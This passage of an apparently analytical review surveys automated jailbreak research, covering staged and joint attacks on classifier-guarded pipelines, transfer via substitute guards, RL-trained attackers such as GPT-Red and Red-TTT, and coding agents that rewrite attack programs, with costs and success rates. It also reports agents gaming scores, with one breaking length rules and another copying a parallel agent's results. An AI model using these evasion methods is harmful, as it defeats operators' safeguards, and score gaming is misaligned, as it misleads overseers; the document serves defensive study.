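STACK attacks the target model first, using PAP to rewrite the requests. PAP doesn't adapt to replies, so STACK can do this before it has found a way past the classifiers. It then searches for a string that gets the rewritten requests past the input classifier. Finally, it searches for a second string that the target model has to repeat in its answer to get that answer past the output classifier.

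Every candidate in the last stage has to go through the whole pipeline, and the program counts it as a failure if it sets off the input classifier. The stages are therefore not completely separate, because the last search has to preserve what the earlier one achieved.

Each classifier returns only a yes or no. To get a finer score, the program tries a candidate string on a batch of requests and calculates the share that the classifier admits. This also favours strings that work on many requests, so the result tends to be universal. However, the reported settings imply about 260,000 verdicts for one run against the input classifier, the same order of magnitude as Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed against Anthropic's classifiers. A real staged attack can therefore take far more queries than the 300 tries in the opening example.

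The researchers ran the search against the input classifier 20 times with different random seeds and chose three of the resulting strings. For each of these, they ran the search against the output classifier 20 times. They then tested four promising pairs of strings on the whole pipeline. The best pair had a success rate of 71% on ClearHarm, with 40 PAP rewrites allowed per request. The searches had used StrongREJECT requests, so the strings also worked on requests they had not been selected on.

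The four pairs varied in how well they worked, even though each string had done well in its own stage. The 71% is the best result of four, so a single run might well do worse. An attacker could also keep only the best pair, but would have to do all the runs to find it. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other target models and on StrongREJECT, using four seeds, and reported success rates above 30% even in the worst case.

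The searches took 507 hours in total on H100 graphics processors and cost about $1,000. The output stage accounted for 436 of those hours, partly because the target model had to answer every candidate. The total excludes the cost of trying different settings beforehand, which the researchers call considerable.

### What evading the classifiers costs the attacker

STACK's prompts worked less well than ordinary PAP prompts against the target model alone. The added strings and instructions sometimes made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant. The factor $c$ in the opening example represents this interference.

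With the best pair of strings, the success rate against the full pipeline was close to the rate for the same prompts with the classifiers removed, so most of the remaining failures came from the target model, not the classifiers. PAP alone had succeeded on 99% of requests against the unprotected model, so the drop to 71% was mainly a side effect of evading the classifiers. The classifiers therefore gave some protection even against an attack that usually got past them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce this interference by scoring each new part on how well it preserves the success of earlier stages.

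The experiment does not show that a staged attack is better than a joint one, because McKenzie and colleagues did not run a joint search with the same resources. PAP did not target the classifiers, while STACK used hundreds of hours of computing on them, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of how much of STACK's success came from working in stages.

### Optimizing against the guard and the model together

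A joint attack appeared in April 2025 from Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025), in *DualBreach*. It combines the attacker's aims in one quantity to be minimized:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}} + \lambda_2\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}}$ is low when the guard model rates the prompt as safe. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}$ is low when the target is likely to open its reply by agreeing. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the target is likely to open with a refusal, so the formula subtracts it. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. In practice, the program alternates between a step that lowers the guard's score and a step that makes the target more likely to comply.

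These steps need gradients, which an outsider cannot compute without the target's weights. DualBreach therefore optimizes the prompt on a local model, Llama-3-8B, and contacts the real system only after a judge rates the local model's answer as harmful. If the guard is closed as well, the attacker can train a proxy on its verdicts. Huang and colleagues trained proxies for OpenAI's moderation service with 1,100 examples and for Google's with 1,600.

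In DualBreach's main test, Llama Guard 3 protected a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the attack could make up to 40 queries per request. DualBreach succeeded on 93.67% of requests, averaged over three sets of 100 requests, and needed 1.77 queries per success. PAP succeeded on 88.33%, with 3.43 queries per success. Llama Guard 3 has public weights, so the attack apparently used the guard itself rather than a proxy in this test.

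DualBreach begins by having a language model write a prompt that looks harmless, following an instruction based on earlier work on persuasion. Huang and colleagues tested how well this starting prompt works without optimization, allowing one attempt per request. The table shows their results averaged over the three sets of requests. The middle columns count successes against a model behind Llama Guard 3.

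| Prompt | Admitted by Llama Guard 3 | Success on Llama-3-8B | Success on Qwen2.5-7B | Success on GPT-3.5 | Success on GPT-4 | Admitted by Google's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 20% | 13% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 41% |
| Starting prompt only | 95% | 52% | 73% | 66% | 56% | 35% |
| Starting prompt and joint optimization | 95% | 52% | 77% | 74% | 61% | 43% |

The starting prompt accounts for most of the success. Optimization added 0 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target model. It did not get any more prompts past Llama Guard 3, the guard it was optimizing against, but there was little room for improvement because that guard already let through 95% of the starting prompts. Joint optimization might matter more against a guard that blocks the starting prompt, but the experiments did not test this.

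The judge was also lenient. Half its score was for the absence of refusal words and half for a language model's rating of the answer, and a total of 0.7 out of 1 counted as success. An answer with no refusal words therefore needed a rating of only 0.4 out of 1. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the starting prompt has moved so far from the original request that an honest answer would not contain what the attacker wanted. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, counted only answers with the highest harm rating as successes, so DualBreach's 93.67% and STACK's 71% are not comparable.

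When Llama Guard 3 checked GPT-4's responses as well as the prompts, PAP's success rate on one set of requests fell from 80% to 67%, but DualBreach's fell only from 91% to 90%. DualBreach's prompts may have often produced harmful answers that the guard missed. The judge's leniency could also explain the small drop, since many of the answers may have been mild enough to pass the guard but still met the judge's low standard.

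### Fusing existing attacks into one prompt

An attacker can also prepare for several layers in advance by combining techniques that have worked against each. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UniAttack, a program that does this automatically. It starts with a library of published attacks, sorted by whether they target input filters, the model's safety training or checks on the output. It then selects at least three that cover different layers and tries them on a model.

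A language model then condenses each attack into a single sentence, which the program keeps if it has at least half the original attack's success rate. A language model next merges the remaining sentences into a template and rewrites the template to remove contradictions, which reduces interference. The program keeps a template only if it succeeds more often in trials than every attack it draws on. After this preparation, each forbidden request takes one query.

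Wang and colleagues tested UniAttack with 520 requests on eight commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its average success rate was 87%, compared with 25% to 53% for four earlier attacks. Its lowest rate was 36%, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where none of the earlier attacks exceeded about 2%. Most of the eight models were several generations old by 2026.

These tests provide little evidence about layers, because outsiders cannot see which safeguards protected each commercial model. In a more direct test, the researchers took a version of Llama 3 without safety training and added a keyword filter, safety alignment and refusal policies. UniAttack's success rate fell from 98% to 60%. The rate for LLM-Fuzzer, which repeatedly mutates existing jailbreaks, fell from nearly 100% to 42%, and the rate for an attack that encodes requests in a cipher fell from 93% to 1%.

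However, the baselines may not have worked properly. PAIR succeeded on only 29% of requests against the unprotected version of Llama 3, which should have answered most of them. UniAttack succeeded on 62% against the same model, even with both its main components removed. Either PAIR's rewriting lost the original intent of many requests or the judge failed to recognize harmful answers, and either problem would make UniAttack look better by comparison.

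### Does UniAttack need to know the defence?

Wang and colleagues removed each component to test its contribution. One variant used a fixed set of features instead of extracting them from attacks, and another used the extracted features without building a template. The average success rate across the eight commercial models was 87% for the full system, 46% without feature extraction, 54% without templates and 0% without either.

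The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, removing the templates lowered the success rate only from 96% to 83%, while removing feature extraction lowered it to 27%. On DeepSeek's chat model, templates mattered more than feature extraction. Many of the percentages can't come from 520 requests but fit samples of 60 or 100, so the variants were probably tested on fewer requests than the full system.

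This experiment supports the claim that both components help, but it does not test the idea behind the attack, that each technique in the prompt defeats a different layer. Testing that would require removing one technique at a time and recording which layer then blocks the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the fused prompts do not rely on tuning for a particular model or on knowledge of the defence. This is true only in the narrow sense that UniAttack does not need to know which classifier a company uses or how it is configured. People devised the techniques in its library, and the researchers sorted them by the type of defence they are meant to beat. The language model that writes the templates also learns from examples written by people. Because the attack uses so much prior knowledge about how pipelines work, its success gives little evidence of what generic search could achieve.

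The program also tests candidate features and templates on models and revises those that do badly. The reported figures of 1.01 to 2.81 queries per success are the reciprocals of the success rates, so they cover the use of a finished template but not these trial runs. Reusing a template on many requests would make the development work per request small, until an operator learned to recognize the template.

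### Preparing the attack on a substitute

If all refusals look alike, the attacker cannot work through the real pipeline in stages, but it can do so on a substitute it controls and then transfer the result. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with a second version of STACK against the Gemma 2 pipeline that had stopped all three earlier attacks. The substitute used Qwen3 classifiers with much simpler instructions and no examples.

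With access to the substitute's scores, the program searched for one string for each classifier. The researchers then combined the strings with PAP rewrites and sent them to the target pipeline. The attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests, less than half the rate of the direct version. The search took only 15 hours of computing on H100 processors and cost about $30. Scores guide a search better than yes-or-no verdicts, and the substitute also let the program test the output classifier directly on stored harmful responses instead of waiting for the target model to write new ones.

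McKenzie and colleagues describe the result as initial evidence that an attack can succeed without access to the target pipeline. However, to save time, they chose the best strings by testing them on the target's separate classifiers, which an attacker without that access could not do. The 33% is therefore likely higher than such an attacker would get by sending one untested pair.

The researchers point out that an attacker could instead test pairs of strings on the full pipeline. But the numbers of strings would then multiply again instead of adding, though on a smaller scale. With ten strings for each classifier, separate tests need 20 trials (10 + 10), while the full pipeline has 100 possible pairs (10 × 10). The attacker would not have to test every pair equally, because it could soon drop those that kept failing. Even so, the finished attack's 40 queries per request do not include this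 selection.

### Why resemblance matters

Transfer helps only if the two pipelines make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that one random string in 10,000 fools the target's classifier. If the substitute's mistakes were unrelated to the target's, a string that fooled the substitute would be no more likely than a random one to fool the target. If one in ten of the strings that fool the substitute also fools the target, the attacker needs about ten candidates, and the number of queries that the target's operator can observe falls by a factor of a thousand.

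McKenzie and colleagues tried only one substitute for this pipeline, so they did not measure how the attack's success depends on the substitute's resemblance to the pipeline. The two sets of classifiers came from different companies and had different instructions, but both were general chat models that answered yes or no to a question about harm. That similarity may have been enough for some strings to transfer.

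In DualBreach, by contrast, Huang and colleagues optimized prompts on Llama Guard 3 and then sent them to other guards. Two open-source systems, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, let through between 85% and 100% of them. OpenAI's moderation service let through all of them, but it had already let through 86% to 99% of the original requests, so this was a weak test of transfer. Google's service let through 43% of the optimized prompts and 41% of the original requests, so the harmless appearance that worked so well on Llama Guard 3 gave almost no advantage there.

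A trained proxy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Huang and colleagues made three proxies for Google's service, which admitted up to 31 percentage points more of the original requests than the real service. An attacker who optimized against such a lenient copy might stop too early, with prompts that the real service would still block. Huang and colleagues think the mismatch may have arisen because Google's service doesn't specify a definite threshold. The proxies for OpenAI's service were much closer, but that service admits nearly everything, which makes it easy to copy.

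### Streaming and stronger classifiers

All the output classifiers in the STACK experiments read the complete response. In the transfer version of the attack, the string meant to fool the output classifier comes after the harmful text, so a classifier that checked the response as it streamed would read the harmful text first. McKenzie and colleagues could not get a string at the start of the response to transfer, and they conclude that their transfer attack would not work against streaming classifiers. The direct version puts its string at the start, so it might still work, but they did not test this.

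Streaming might also let attackers reconstruct much of a harmful answer from the fragments that appear before the classifier blocks the rest.

The models were also small. The target had 14 billion parameters, and the strongest pipeline used classifiers with nine billion. A large AI company could run bigger classifiers and train them specifically to resist attack. McKenzie and colleagues expect their general findings, but not necessarily the success rates, to hold for stronger pipelines. The results also do not cover exchange classifiers, which judge the prompt and response together.

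One improvement they suggest is to combine several classifiers. Huang and colleagues tried this with EGuard, which learns from examples how to weigh the outputs of five guards. It admitted 90%, 100% and 74% of DualBreach's prompts on the three sets of requests, compared with 97%, 100% and 87% for Llama Guard 3 alone, though the prompts had not been adapted to EGuard. Google's service, one of the five guards, admitted only 41% to 45% of the same prompts. A pipeline that refused any prompt flagged by at least one guard would have admitted no more than that, but Huang and colleagues warn that under such a rule one poor guard can cause many false alarms.

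## Attackers that are trained, and agents that rewrite the attack program

STACK, DualBreach and UniAttack look for better prompts, but each follows a procedure that its designers fixed in advance. Researchers have also automated improvements to the attacker itself. One way is to train the attacker model on its successes and failures. Another is to have a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software, rewrite the attack program.

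### Rewarding an attacker

Perez and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning in 2022. Many recent systems use a version that compares attempts in groups. The attacker model writes several candidate prompts for the same request, the target answers each one, and a judge turns each answer into a reward $r_i$. The training program then calculates how far each reward lies above or below the group's average $\bar r$:

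$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

A training step makes candidates with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and candidates with a negative one less likely. The usual form of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

If every candidate fails and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the weights do not change. A strict pipeline can therefore leave a new attacker with nothing to learn from, a problem that Boundary Point Jailbreaking also had to overcome. This makes the design of the reward very important.

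In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used a reward with three levels. Output that the program could not read as an attack earned the least, a well-formed attack that failed earned slightly more, and a successful attack earned much more. This teaches the model to follow the format early on, but gives no extra credit for attacks that nearly succeed.

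The NVIDIA researchers wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester describes in words, even if no reliable classifier for that goal exists yet. They took goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for scoring the answers. A judge model applied the rubric during training. They trained the attacker, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, on about 36,000 instructions produced this way.

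Padmakumar and colleagues then tested the trained attacker on goals not used in its training, and used garak's detectors to decide which attacks had succeeded. The detectors had played no part in training, so the attacker could not have learned to exploit their mistakes. The trained model did better than the untrained one on both familiar and new goals. The targets were open models without any added safety layers.

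Qwen3-8B had also been through ordinary safety training before it became an attacker. Most of the models Rahman and colleagues tried refused to write attacks, but someone who has a model's weights can evidently train it to write them.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker for success does nothing to keep its attacks varied. Suppose it starts by using two kinds of attack equally often, one with a success rate of 60% and the other with 50%, and each round of training scales the share of each kind in proportion to its success rate. The ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds, the first kind makes up 97% of attempts, even though the second is nearly as effective.

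Real training is less regular than this, but the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained became repetitive in the same way. Such an attacker soon stops being useful to a defender, because a target trained on its output learns to resist only one kind of attack. Perez and colleagues used a penalty to preserve some variety, and OpenAI has since tried changing the opponents.

### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. The attacker may alter one piece of untrusted material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a set of ordinary files, but not the agent's privileged files. It gets limited information about the task, usually the user's latest message and the material's original text. It can test drafts on the defending model a limited number of times. After a test,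 it sometimes gets a full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens, which is more than most outsiders could obtain.

GPT-Red uses these tests to revise its attack step by step. In an experiment with an untrained attacker model, revising an attack this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased.

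Training uses self-play, in which the attacker, GPT-Red, and a defender model learn by competing. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address. GPT-Red tries out drafts and submits one attack. Software and judge models check that the attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, while the defender earns one only if it both resists the attack and completes the user's task. If resisting were enough, the defender could earn rewards by refusing to do anything. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

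Training also included some jailbreaks, which were rewarded according to how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful one possible. The researchers had to exclude attacks that already contained the forbidden information and only asked the defender to translate or reformat it. Even so, attackers in OpenAI's experiments learned to exploit flaws in the grading. When one defender was told to avoid Unicode symbols, the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The grading code counted this as a violation, so the attack earned a reward without revealing a real weakness.

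In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one kind of attack and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. When the researchers trained the attacker against a fixed defender, it did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few attacks.

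In preliminary experiments with a single learning defender, the attacker still often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would beat them all. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. An attacker facing an unknown pipeline would need the same ability, but these defenders had no separate safety layers.

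For the main run, the researchers started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and included defenders up to GPT-5.5 itself. The run used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and the researchers call it the largest documented safety training run. Few other organisations could repeat it, but someone who obtained the finished model could use it without repeating the training.

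### GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one written by a model, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the average success rate of the human attacks when it had a single attempt and could not test drafts, and it did much better when it could test them. GPT-Red did best, although it had not been trained on the scenarios or the goals.

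The researchers point out that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. The competition had fixed the scenarios and goals, so the comparison left out the work of choosing them.

In a second test, the attacker had ten tasks that each required making a coding agent leak data. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 used the same tools and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. This pattern held over three runs of each model.

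GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, much as STACK's transfer attack used a substitute pipeline. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. Operators can guard against such losses by having ordinary software, rather than the model, check who may change prices or cancel orders.

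### Using the attacks to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI began training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.2, and it used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6. To test whether this training helped against unfamiliar attacks, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held back one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and 89% in the best case.

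When GPT-Red attacked successive models in the competition scenarios, its success rate fell with each generation, to below 4% on GPT-5.6. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

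GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. The smaller controlled runs are better evidence for the method. In those runs, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed one.

The 4% figure also comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. GPT-Red had itself trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test and might find attacks that GPT-Red missed. But Wallace and colleagues ran the test without the safeguards that OpenAI places around its models, and they say this makes the success rate higher than a real attacker would achieve. The results therefore measure the target model's own resistance, mostly to prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training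 on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images.

### Learning during the attack

GPT-Red can revise an attack for a new target, but its weights stay fixed after training. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) continues training during the attack. For each forbidden request, the attacker starts from the same open model with a small set of additional weights. It writes a group of prompts, scores the target's replies and adjusts the additional weights before writing the next group. It discards the adjusted weights after the attack.

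An attacker needs only one success per request, so a good average matters less than the best attempt. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual advantage with one that favours the highest rewards. For a group of $n$ candidates,

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

Suppose four candidates earn rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −1.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 1.75, so training would reinforce the last two. With $\beta = 2$, the new formula gives about −0.25, −0.25, −0.13 and 0.63, so training reinforces only the best. Red-TTT raises $\beta$ as the attack proceeds, so moderately good attempts still contribute to the early updates. It also reuses a few of its best earlier prompts in later updates.

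The reward combines several signals because a plain yes or no would be "no" for nearly every attempt at a hard request. The main signal is a classifier's confidence that the reply fulfils the request. Another scores how specific and convincing the reply is, and the program lowers this score if the prompt has drifted from the original subject.

Hu and colleagues compared Red-TTT with Best-of-N, giving each method 120 prompts per request. Best-of-N here means drawing independent prompts from the same attacker model without any learning. (The earlier attack of that name makes random edits to the text.) The comparison covered three kinds of attacker and four target models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests from HarmBench. The average ASR was 55.9% with Best-of-N and 72.4% with Red-TTT. Red-TTT had the higher ASR in all twelve combinations of attacker and target, by 9 to 23 percentage points.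 It even improved the one attacker that had already been trained for jailbreaking with reinforcement learning.

The budgets were equal only in the number of prompts the attacker wrote. Red-TTT also prompted the target to rate its own replies, which roughly doubled the number of calls to the target. The extra calls probably do not explain the gain. In the one case where the researchers measured how many prompts the attacker without learning needed to match Red-TTT, it needed about 17 times as many.

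The choice of judge is a more serious concern, since the classifier that supplied much of the reward also determined which attacks counted as successes. Hu and colleagues had a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, rescore the results for the simplest of the three attackers. Red-TTT still led on every target, but its average lead shrank from about 19 percentage points to 9, and to 7.5 under a stricter rubric. On gpt-oss-20b, its success rate dropped from 47.5% to 7.5%. The researchers conclude that the effect survives the change of judge. Its direction does, but more than half of the average lead disappeared, so the attacker had probably learned in part what this particular classifier scores highly.

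Two other results are reasons for caution. PAIR and TAP averaged only about 14% with the same number of prompts, and in a few combinations they did worse than a single attempt by the underlying attacker. Xu and colleagues had measured about 50% for PAIR on other models, so the versions tested here may not have worked well. The gain from learning also depends on the details. On Llama-3-8B, changing almost any part of the method, including how often the method updated the weights, lowered the ASR from 66% to between 46% and 56%, compared with 49% for Best-of-N.

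Red-TTT is the only one of these trained attackers whose designers also tested it against a separate safety layer. They placed an input guard in front of Llama-3-8B and kept it there throughout the attacker's training. A blocked prompt produced an empty reply, which counted as a failed attack.

| Input guard | Best-of-N | Red-TTT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 77.5% | 13.0 |
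| Llama Guard 3 | 50.5% | 63.0% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 45.5% | 59.0% | 13.5 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 49.5% | 62.0% | 12.5 |

These rates are higher than those in the main comparison because they leave out a check for refusal phrases. Each guard reduced the success of both attackers by about the same amount. Red-TTT therefore kept its lead, but the results give no evidence that it learned to evade the guards specifically. If it had, the guards should have reduced its success less than that of the attacker that did not learn.

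### An agent that edits the attack

Training changes how an attacker model writes but not the program around it, which decides, for example, which tactics to combine and which targets to try them on. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft gave an AI agent this program to edit. They adapted autoresearch, a method in which an agent edits a program, runs it, and keeps the change if a measured score improves.

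In AutoRISE, the agent is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and it may edit a single file that contains the whole attack strategy. A separate program, which the agent may not change, runs the strategy for five minutes and calculates a score:

$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + v + c_h + c_t)$$

Here $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and $v$ is the share of prompts that differ enough from those in recent cycles. The last two terms measure how many kinds of harm and how many targets the successes cover. The agent keeps its edit if $S$ is higher than before and otherwise restores the old version. It also receives success rates for each tactic and target, sample replies and the judges' reasons. It uses these to choose its next edit and to explain the result in notes, which it keeps for later cycles.

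The target's answers vary from run to run, so a useless edit can be kept because of one lucky cycle. When Gautam and colleagues resent successful prompts, only about 29% worked a second time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Average success rates over a whole set of prompts were much more stable.

To find out what the agent gained from editing code, the researchers ran three versions of it against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each, restricting what the agent could do in two of them. All three started with the same nine tactics, written by people.

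| What the agent could change | Average ASR in late cycles | Highest ASR in any cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, such as how often to use each tactic | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Numbers and new entries in the tactic library | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Anything in the strategy file | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The agent with full freedom wrote eight new prompt-building functions that combined the original tactics, and chose among them according to the kind of harm. Gautam and colleagues conclude that searching over programs finds attacks that narrower searches cannot. The averages from late cycles support this, but the best cycles of the two freer agents were almost equal. The score rewards novelty, so an agent could not simply repeat its best prompts. New library entries stayed novel for only a cycle or two, while the agent with full freedom could keep changing the structure of its prompts. Full freedom may therefore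 matter more to a tester who wants a steady supply of different attacks than to an attacker who needs one that works. The comparison also covers only one target, to which the researchers added no safety layers.

### How far AutoRISE's attacks transfer

Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE once against four moderately protected models and once against two with stronger protection, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They selected 200 successful prompts from each run. They then sent both sets, along with eight existing collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, to 11 models.

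On the five models that were not targets during development, the first set had an average ASR of 40%, compared with 23% for the best existing collection, which is the 17-point gain the researchers report. However, the first set succeeded 88% of the time on one of the five, GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to a development target, GPT-4.1. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, and the gain falls to 8.5 points. On two of the other models, Grok 4 and Kimi-K2.5, an existing collection did better than the first set.

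The existing collections were also fixed lists of prompts, which the researchers sent unchanged. Some consist of plain harmful requests that any well-trained model should refuse. The test compares sets of prompts, so it does not show how AutoRISE would compare with a search such as TAP that could adapt to each target.

The run against the stronger models produced prompts that transferred more evenly, with success rates of 40.5% to 44.5% on four of the five unfamiliar models and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. The nine original tactics succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time in this run, so the agent had to look further. It settled on two techniques, encoding the request and using many examples, which together accounted for 97% of its successes. The final set succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with at most 1.4% and 11.0% for the existing collections.

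Both kinds of attack were already public, although Gautam and colleagues describe them as the agent's inventions. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic researchers described jailbreaks built from many examples. The agent's instructions also included a list of attack techniques and hints about strongly protected models. The agent's contribution was to choose, implement and combine ideas that worked on a particular target.

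The two runs took about 15 hours and $116 in model usage fees, more than half of which went to the judges. Neither run required training a model or renting GPUs. STACK's searches cost more, but they had to beat two classifiers as well as a target model.

### An agent that designs search algorithms

An agent can also work on algorithms like GCG, which use a model's weights to find an effective string of tokens. In *Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026), the agent, also Claude Code with Opus 4.6, received 33 published attack methods and their results. It repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next one, but it never wrote the attack strings itself.

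The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI that labels text as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded if the guard labelled the request as safe. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of the requests, and the best algorithms from two runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The researchers chose the best algorithm from each run by its score on these same 40 requests, so the 75% and 80% figures are probably a little high. The 47.5% figure benefits from a similar advantage because it is the best result among the existing methods.

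A string that fools the guard is only part of an attack on a pipeline, and finding one in this way requires the guard's weights. An attacker can get those weights if the operator uses a published guard model, so these results support McKenzie and colleagues' advice to keep classifiers private.

In a second experiment, the agent developed algorithms for making three ordinary models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best existing method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. The agent had never worked with this model or with prompt injection, so it had evidently found better general search methods. The target was again a single model, and the attack only had to make it output one harmless word.

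Most of the new algorithms combined parts of published ones or changed their settings, and Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new idea among them. They also measured how much the agents depended on the published methods. Opus 4.6 reduced the error on the random-token task to 0.12 when given all 33 methods, and to 2.12 when given only GCG and internet access. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03 under the same conditions. Even in the restricted version, Opus 4.6 found another published method online and used it.

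Some agents improved their scores in ways that did not improve the attack. In one run against the guard model, Claude stopped making real progress and began using longer strings than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. The score on the training request improved, but success on the other requests did not. An agent based on GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same computers and tried to build on them, until the researchers stopped it. Testing on requests the agent has never had access to can expose the first kind of cheating, but preventing the second requires isolating the runs from each other.

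Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated research before its designers call it robust. This seems reasonable for defences with published weights, since the attack adapts to the defence and does not depend on one evaluator's skill. Passing would still not prove much, because the researchers regard current agents as a lower limit on what automated research can do.

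*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to design whole attack workflows, including how a program drafts, checks and revises its prompts. In each generation, GPT-5 wrote several candidate programs, and the best one joined an archive that informed the next generation. The resulting programs had success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B, none of which had added safety layers. The programs could query the judge while they searched, which makes a high success rate easier to reach. A second judge gave the answers from Llama-2-7B an average score of 0.58 out of 1, so many of them were probably less harmful than the 96% rate suggests.

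### What the attackers started with

None of these projects started without human knowledge about jailbreaks, and none attacked a complete pipeline with known input and output layers.

| Attacker | Target in the main tests | Knowledge available at the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Models acting as agents, without the usual outer safeguards | Whatever GPT-5.5 had learned in training |
| NVIDIA's attacker | Bare open models | Disguises suggested by a larger language model |
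| Red-TTT | Bare models, with one input guard in a separate test | A short instruction naming common tactics, a set of published templates, or earlier jailbreak training |
| AutoRISE | Single models reached through online services | Nine tactics written by people, and hints in the agent's instructions |
| Claudini | One guard model, and one model trained to resist prompt injection | 33 published algorithms |
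| AgenticRed | Bare open models | Two attack workflows built by the researchers |

A full pipeline with several safety layers would make learning harder for all of these attackers. If it returned the same blank refusal to every blocked prompt, a trained attacker would get the same reward for every attempt until one got through, and a coding agent would lose the detailed replies it uses to plan its edits. Both could practise on a substitute first, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine, but none of these experiments tried this against a system with several layers.

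## Generic search compared with hand-written strategies and human testers

Every attacker in the previous section started with some human knowledge about jailbreaks, so its results don't show how well it would do without any. Some other researchers give the attacker no strategies, while others give it a library of strategies and study how best to use them. The two approaches are hard to compare because the experiments also differ in many other ways.

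### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two methods requires the same target version, attacker model and judge. Results for Best-of-N show how much test conditions matter. Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of about 18% across ten models, while *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists 88.7% on GPT-4o and 78.0% on Claude 3.5. A different number of tries probably explains much of the gap.

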